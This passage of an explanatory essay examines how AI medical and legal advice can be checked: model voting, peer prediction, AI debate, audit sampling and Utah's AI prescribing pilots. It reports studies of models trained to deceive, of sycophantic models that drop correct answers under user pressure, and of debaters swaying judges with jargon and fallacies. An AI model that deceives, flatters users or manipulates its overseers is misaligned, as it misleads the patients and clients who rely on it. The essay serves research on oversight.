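AI models make poorer panels because they make more of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

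Without an answer key, nobody knows which model is best, so voting can help, even though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, so a user who picked one at random would do about ten percentage points worse than the vote. But voting doesn't help on questions that most of the models get wrong.

Whether agreement between models indicates a correct answer also depends on the subject. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks whose answers could not be easily verified and found no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. On reasoning problems, however, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models was the best way to choose among candidate answers, provided the models' errors were not closely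 correlated. Models that miscalculate tend to reach different wrong answers, but a popular misconception or an overruled case can lead them all to the same one.

### Rewarding a report for what it predicts

Rewarding simple agreement also gives judges a reason to hide unusual findings. Suppose two radiologists read the same X-rays and each calls 20% of them suspicious. Each calls an X-ray suspicious 40% of the time when the other does, and 15% of the time when the other does not. If they are paid a bonus for agreeing, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow has a 60% chance of earning it by saying "clear" but only a 40% chance by saying "suspicious".

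Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a remedy called peer prediction. It rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report, whether or not the two match. A common form of the score is

score = log P(peer's report | own report) − log P(peer's report)

The second term is the baseline, meaning what one would have predicted without the first report. For the radiologist who sees the shadow, the expected score for honestly saying "suspicious" is

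0.4 × log(0.40/0.20) + 0.6 × log(0.60/0.80) ≈ 0.10

For saying "clear" it is

0.4 × log(0.15/0.20) + 0.6 × log(0.85/0.80) ≈ −0.08

Peer prediction rewards reviewers more for reporting honestly, even when a colleague will probably disagree, and nobody has to establish the correct answer. It is meant to change what reviewers report, whereas the Dawid–Skene method estimates how accurate they are. The original version of peer prediction, however, requires whoever runs it to know in advance the probabilities used to calculate the rewards.

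In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) removed that requirement by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 lawyers in August 2026 whether the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Thirty have read *Trump v. Slaughter* and say yes, but expect only 25% of the group to agree. The other 70 haven't heard of the ruling, say no, and expect 5% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 11% (0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 5), while the actual share is 30%. "Yes" is therefore surprisingly popular, even though most lawyers in the group reject it.

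The full score for a lawyer who gives answer k is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ is the actual share for an answer, ȳ is the group's prediction (a geometric mean), and y is the lawyer's own prediction. The first part rewards a surprisingly common answer, and the second penalises a bad prediction. Each lawyer who knows the ruling scores about 1.30 and each of the others about −0.56.

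*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes a related rule that treats the surprisingly popular answer as the true one. The rule works in this example because the people who know the new law also know that others don't. But the same pattern can occur with a false belief. Suppose five doctors in 100 believe in a useless remedy and expect 10% of the group to share their view, while the other 95 expect 1%. The average prediction is 1.45% and the actual share is 5%, so the rule treats the belief in the remedy as true. Prelec designed the original score to reward honest answers, which is a more modest aim than finding the truth.

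### Peer prediction with AI models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one answer's text before and after seeing another answer. An answer scores well if seeing it makes the others easier to predict. The expert can be very weak because it only has to predict text, not identify the correct answer.

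The 37,079 questions covered 85 fields, including medicine and law. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. Although the expert model used for the scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters, training with these scores worked better than training with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

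That is good evidence that peer prediction can discourage lying, but much weaker evidence that it can correct an honest mistake. Only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, so the other three models' answers could serve as examples of honest ones. Qiu and colleagues also note that the same training had little effect on models that had not first been trained to deceive.

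*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies Prelec's score to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers sampled a group of answers from one model, had it predict how the group would answer, and used the score as the reward in training. Training reduced the share of answers the model changed under user pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.

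The model could presumably already produce many of the right answers but abandoned them too easily. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their method elicits the model's beliefs, which may be false. When a patient insists on an unnecessary antibiotic, the training would improve the advice of a model that initially recommended against it. If the model favored the antibiotic from the start, the training could make it defend the mistake more firmly.

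A bias that all the judges share can even increase the reward. Suppose both radiologists learned from the same textbook that a certain harmless shadow is suspicious. They now flag the same 20% of X-rays, so each report predicts the other perfectly. Their average score rises from about 0.03 to 0.50, although their diagnoses get worse. Deliberate coordination would have a similar effect, and Qiu and colleagues leave that problem open.

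AI judges make the same errors often enough to matter. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Many of those judgments would probably have scored as informative under peer prediction.

### Two models argue before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less expert judge decides which one is right. The idea is that a flaw is easier to recognise when someone points it out than to find alone.

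In the case against a federal agency, for example, a layperson who looks up the 30-day appeal deadline that one model cites may be satisfied. The opposing model only has to point to the 60-day rule in the next paragraph, which the layperson might never have found but can understand.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

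The experiment closest to medical advice is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025). People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims such as that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played both the debaters and the single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued, and both people and AI models judged.

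| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate (%) | Accuracy before and after a single adviser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, same topics | 84.9 → 90.4 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same topics | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, same topics | 72.3 → 47.5 | not tested |

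Debate helped human judges in both experiments. In the second, the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it, so their gain is less impressive than it looks. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debate, but its drop could be due to chance.

The results may be mixed partly because a judge gains little from a debater who is no better than the judge at recognising the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that no debate among small AI judges beat its strongest member working alone on right-or-wrong verdicts.

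The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate, because the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions where the adviser defended the truth and in 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37), compared with 70.1% after debate. The two methods would do equally well if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful on questions where a model is often wrong or may be trying to mislead.

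Asking several people to judge the same debate may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate had no measurable benefit.

### When the better speaker wins

A debater's style of arguing can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used jargon, longer speeches, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case, while the facts stayed the same. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

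The average technique may have less effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also could not show a reliable effect for any single technique. But a debater trained to win would presumably learn whatever works on its judges. Medicine and law are full of impressive jargon, and a patient or client may struggle to tell which technical terms are necessary.

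### When both sides cite the same faulty source

In the experiments with COVID-19 claims and detective stories, the researchers treated the debaters' sources as correct. They took the reference answers about COVID-19 from journal articles, and the detective stories came with solutions. If one of those articles had been wrong, a debater who defended its conclusion would have counted as truthful, and a judge who spotted the error would have been marked wrong.

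Debate can still expose some problems with a shared source. A debater can show that the opponent misquoted a trial, left out its side effects, or applied it to a patient the trial would have excluded. A debater can also attack the source itself, for example by pointing out that a trial had only 40 participants or that its tables do not add up. Invented data could go unnoticed, as with any check of a trial report.

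In a 1979 debate about ulcers, one model might have recommended milk as a treatment while the other argued that bacteria cause the disease. The second model would have been right, but it would have had almost nothing to cite, while the first could have cited textbooks and nearly every specialist. A judge who weighed the evidence carefully would have chosen milk. The second model might at least have shown the judge how weak the evidence for milk was, so the debate would be more useful if the judge could also rule "not established".

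The legal version is easier to fix. If both models search a database that ends in May 2026, neither can find *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the debater arguing that the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner can only criticise the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. A current database would settle the matter. Debaters should therefore search separately and in different sources. It would also help to use two different models. When one model argues both sides, as in the studies by Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, neither side can raise a fact that the model hasn't learned and can't find.

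Even real opponents can miss an important source that would help them. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, Louisiana would have gained from citing a federal law that everyone overlooked.

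## How could AI advice in use be audited, and by whom?

A hospital or legal helpline can estimate how often its AI system gives harmful advice, which consistency checks and debates do not show, by having experts check a sample of the system's past answers. The estimate also requires finding out how many errors the experts miss.

### Choosing the answers to check

Auditors of a health service's chatbot should define a serious error before they see any answers, so that they can't adjust the definition to suit the result. One possible definition is "advice that could plausibly lead the patient to take a harmful dose or delay urgent care", which is specific enough for two doctors to apply. The definition should include omissions as well as false statements. For a legal service, it might cover a wrong deadline, an overruled case cited as good law, and a strong legal claim that the answer fails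 to mention.

Next, the auditors sample by risk. Suppose 5,000 of the month's questions concern doses, pregnancy or possible emergencies. A simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 30 of these, so the auditors take 300 from the high-risk group and 300 from the other 95,000. They find serious errors in 12 of the high-risk answers (4%) and 3 of the routine ones (1%). To get the overall rate, they weight each group by its share of the traffic:

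0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15%

Dividing all 15 errors by 600 would give an overall error rate of 2.5%, which is too high because high-risk questions make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. Auditors can't skip routine questions, because at these rates the chatbot makes about 200 serious errors a month on high-risk questions and 950 on routine ones. Both error rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 2.1% to 6.9% for high-risk questions and 0.2% to 2.9% for routine ones.

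Auditors should sort conversations by the user's question rather than the chatbot's answer, because a chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will write a reply that looks routine. They should also draw the sample themselves from a complete log, since a company that picks the answers can leave out the bad ones.

### Reviewing the sample

Two reviewers judge each answer without seeing each other's verdict or knowing which version of the model wrote it. Before reading the answer, at least one reviewer should write down what they would have advised. This takes longer, but it is the most reliable way to notice that something is missing from the answer.

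A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 60%.

When the reviewers disagree, a third expert checks the drug label, the statute or the citator and decides. If both views are defensible, the expert records the answer as unsettled instead of counting it as an error. The expert should also recheck some of the answers that both reviewers passed, because two doctors who learned from the same outdated guideline will agree even where it is wrong.

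The auditors use error seeding to measure what the reviewers miss. They might add 60 answers to the pile, 40 with one planted error each and 20 that other experts have already verified. The reviewers know that some answers contain planted errors but not which ones. If they catch 30 of the 40, their detection rate is 75%, and the estimated error rate rises from 1.15% to about 1.5% (1.15 / 0.75). With only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could be from about 59% to 87%, so the corrected figure could be between 1.3% and 2.0%. That range doesn't account for chance in the main sample, which adds further uncertainty.

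This correction assumes that adjudication has removed the false alarms and that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Clinicians who checked discharge documents in the children's emergency department caught 82% of unsupported statements, so an auditor who had planted only that kind of error would have greatly underestimated how many wrongly expanded abbreviations got through. Complaints and incident reports are a good source of realistic errors to plant, because they include mistakes that earlier checks missed.

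### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the reviewers find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability that 300 random answers contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

That holds only if the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch a share d of the serious errors, the upper limit for n answers is

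p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

The junior clinicians in the *npj Digital Medicine* study found 15.8% of hallucinations. If reviewers like them audited 300 answers and found no errors, that would show only that the error rate is below about 6%.

| Answers reviewed without finding a serious error | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error (%) | If they catch 75% (%) | If they catch 15.8% (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
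| 100 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 18.7 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Reviewers who catch 15.8% of errors would have to check about 1,900 answers to bring the limit back down to 1%. Having better reviewers spend more time on 300 answers would probably cost less. In either case, the result applies only to the model version that wrote the answers, so auditors would need a new sample after a major update.

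### What later outcomes add

Auditors can also check patient outcomes, which depend less on anyone's opinion of the advice. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult, an assistant that runs on GPT-4o, in 16 of these clinics. It reads the officer's notes during the visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

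The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the assistant prevented treatment failures.

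The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the assistant saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. A hospital that compared failure rates between wards with and without AI, but didn't adjust for such differences, could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

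Expert reviewers favoured the assistant more clearly. They read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher when the officer had AI help. Better plans may have made little difference to patients, since about 98% in each group avoided treatment failure. The reviewers also judged only what the officer had written, so the assistant may have improved the notes more than the care.

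In the trial, an expert panel also audited 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were clearly so. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the alerts unjustified in 716 cases, so the advice was evidently better than the officers' use of it. But a sample of alerts can't show how often the assistant failed to issue one when it should have.

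Rare harms are the biggest problem for outcome studies. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, far too few to compare. They report that detecting a modest difference in these events would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. A standard calculation gives a similar total. Researchers need about 60,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in a rate of 0.37%, and more if patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes.

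Outcomes also take time to appear. A cancer that an officer overlooked would probably not show up within 14 days. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were already available. A longer follow-up would catch more harms, but the model tested would be even older by the time the results came out.

Auditors also can't tell from an outcome what would have happened with different advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart defect was found by Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, after the assistant prompted a closer check. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. Njeri may well be right, but nobody can repeat the visit without the alert. A control group can show how advice affects patients on average, though not how it affected a particular patient, and most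 AI services have no control group.

Outcomes are even harder to use in law. Many disputes settle, so no judge rules on the point the advice concerned. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that her claim is weak, and she accepts $2,000 for a claim worth $20,000. The settlement looks like a success, and she sees no reason to complain. Someone wrongly told that a deadline has passed may never file, which leaves no court record of the mistake. Even when a judge does rule, a client can win despite bad advice because the other side argued worse.

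A legal service could still track missed deadlines and filings that a court rejects, since neither depends on a final ruling, but these mainly reveal procedural mistakes. An expert would have to review the advice itself to find out whether the tenant's claim was really weak.

### Staged review in Utah

Regulators can make such reviews a condition of permission to operate. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that Utah has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI chooses among preapproved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne.

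ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

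If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Finding none in the second stage would lower that limit to 0.6%, or to 0.75% if the 500 include the first 100. These limits assume that the physician misses nothing. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent from all 600 cases.

The weekly sample is best suited to detecting large changes. Suppose it contains 20 prescriptions, and a software update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 5%. The next sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one serious error, so even a perfect reviewer would have about a one-in-three chance of missing the change that week. Sampling also does little to protect individual patients. In a separate Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's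 *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check about 10% of its renewals after the first 250 for each class of drug, so about nine in ten mistaken renewals would reach the pharmacy unreviewed.

These limits may be acceptable for acne creams. A poor choice will usually cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, and the more serious danger is mistaking another skin problem for acne. The same sample sizes would be too small for blood thinners, where an error in one patient in 200 could cause fatal bleeding.

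### Agreement is not accuracy

Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. They therefore disagreed with up to one in 25, and the figure doesn't show how many of those disagreements concerned a dangerous choice.

Agreement rates also decide whether a company may move to lighter review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and a company that falls short cannot advance. The office says Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

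These thresholds are fairly strict if the physicians are attentive. Suppose 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong and the physicians object to every one. The AI would pass the first test about 44% of the time, because 250 cases leave a lot to chance, but would pass the second less than 1% of the time. If the physicians notice only half of the errors, they disagree with 1% of the decisions, and the same AI passes the first test 89% of the time and the second 46% of the time. If they approved everything, agreement would be perfect regardless of how many decisions were wrong.

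If the requirement is only that physicians agree with the AI, careless reviewing can make an unsafe AI look safe. Planting errors among the cases and also requiring physicians to catch a minimum share of them would address this. During the first stage, the software would have to block any prescription with a planted error before it reached a patient.

It also matters who employs the reviewers. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, and that the physicians who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that these first five months of results came from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has begun an independent review.

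The regulators have corrected one weakness in the sampling. Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used drug might have advanced with hardly any checks. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board demanded that the state shut down the Doctronic pilot, warning that automated refills bypass important safeguards (Medical Economics, 2026). State officials kept it running and pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it will not apply once the AI can send refills directly to pharmacies.

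About three months into the pilot, the state also reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). This is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose symptoms slowly get worse on an unsuitable drug may not connect them with the prescription renewal.

### Who has the means to audit?

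An auditor needs access to the system, money for experts and no stake in the result. In *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody in law has all three. They discuss public benchmarks, but the same obstacles apply to audits of real answers.

| Possible auditor | Main advantages | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Money, technical staff, full access to their own system | They profit from good results, and confidentiality may prevent them from seeing how clients use the product |
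| Law firms | Real questions and expert lawyers | They compete with one another, so they gain by keeping findings secret |
| Academics | Independence and technical skill | They lack money, client data and often access to the products |
| Public bodies | A duty to serve everyone | They lack technical staff and funds |

Developers can choose a test that flatters their product. Paxton AI announced that its tool scored more than 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues point out that the task was to recognise whether one case explicitly overruled another, which a simple program that counts words can do almost perfectly. Magesh and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of about a third for Thomson Reuters' research tool, and the company responded with an internal figure of 10%. Outsiders can't tell why the two figures differ without seeing the questions the company used.

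Academics have less reason to favour a product, but journals usually require them to publish their test questions. Developers may then train on those questions, deliberately or by accident. Researchers also get little credit for repeating an old test on new models, although users need these repeated tests when models change every few months. Public bodies face a further difficulty because the right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year.

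Guha and colleagues suggest three arrangements, each for a different budget. With ample resources, an independent institution would write the questions, test widely used products every year and publish the results. It would be modeled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition systems since 1994 on images that the vendors do not see. Hidden questions are hard to game, and a permanent institution can repeat its tests. But the arrangement depends on steady funding, and they note that government cuts have already made NIST a weaker candidate for the role.

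With about a tenth of that budget, a coordinating body could bring the four groups together. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would supply money and expert lawyers, and developers would give technical support. But the firms would probably push for tests of their own kind of work, and might insist on seeing the results before the public does.

If very little money is available, Guha and colleagues recommend small grants to test the tools that people without a lawyer use in areas such as bankruptcy, housing and child custody. These people are the least able to judge a tool. Access, one of the main obstacles for academics, is also easier here because anyone can open an account with a consumer chatbot. This is therefore the most realistic place to start, although a grant pays for only one round of results, which soon go out of date. Tests with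 invented questions also can't show what people actually ask or which facts they leave out.

An audit of real answers from one system need not be very expensive. At 15 minutes per answer, two reviewers would need about 330 hours between them to check the 600 sampled answers and 60 seeded ones, plus time for adjudication. Legal answers would take longer. Getting access to the log is a greater obstacle, because the company has little reason to open it and it is full of private information.

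Utah's contracts suggest that a regulator can demand access to data in return for granting permission. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can give data to outside auditors vetted by the state after removing details that identify patients. The company remains responsible for monitoring its system and may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

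This works only for companies that need the permission. A general chatbot that gives health information without writing prescriptions has no such contract with Utah. The office that supervises the pilots must also foster innovation, so it has some interest in their success. Publishing the audit results, including the reviewers' detection rates, would let others judge whether that interest had influenced the audit. In law, an auditor would also need clients' consent or another way to protect legal privilege, because a dispute may still be recognizable after names are removed from the file.

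### The professional who signs

US medical boards hold the physician who uses the AI responsible. According to Ashoo, the boards' federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a model reached its recommendation, but the physician must still interpret the advice and justify the decision.

There are good reasons for this rule. The physician knows the patient and can ask a question that the model's output didn't include. An injured patient knows whom to hold responsible, and the threat of a claim gives physicians a reason to check the AI's advice. Excusing them whenever they followed an AI would encourage them to accept its advice without thinking.

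But a single doctor notices too few errors to audit an AI system. Suppose a doctor reads 20 AI answers a day and 0.5% of them contain a serious error. The doctor then encounters one such error every ten working days and, with a detection rate of 15.8%, notices one about every 63 working days, or three months. If an update doubled the error rate, the doctor would notice about two errors in that time instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only someone who pools many doctors' cases or checks a large sample could see that the system had become worse.

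Someone can also be responsible for AI advice without having reviewed it. In Utah's pilots, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even when that physician has only approved the general protocol. The state requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, because courts have rarely considered the question. If companies have to pay damages, their insurers will have a financial reason to demand audits.

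Lawyers are also responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies whether a lawyer, a junior colleague or an AI wrote the text. Professional rules require lawyers to be competent and understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Guha and colleagues point out that lawyers can hardly meet this duty if nobody publishes how often a tool fails.

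Many courts have gone further and require lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Judges can use these disclosures to identify filings that might need closer checking. But Guha and colleagues criticise the rules for treating all uses alike. A lawyer who used AI to shorten a paragraph makes the same disclosure as one who used it to find cases. As more lawyers use AI, judges will learn less from the disclosures. It would be more useful for lawyers to state who read each cited authority and when someone last checked that it was still good law.

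Sanctions come too late for some clients, such as the defendant in *Farris*, who had to wait for new briefs. The threat of sanctions may make other lawyers more careful, but it works only when a judge or an opponent notices the mistake.

People who represent themselves make the same certification under Rule 11, often without access to a citator. When someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor or accept a settlement, no professional signs the answer. Unless that person keeps a copy, the only record of the advice is in the chatbot company's log.
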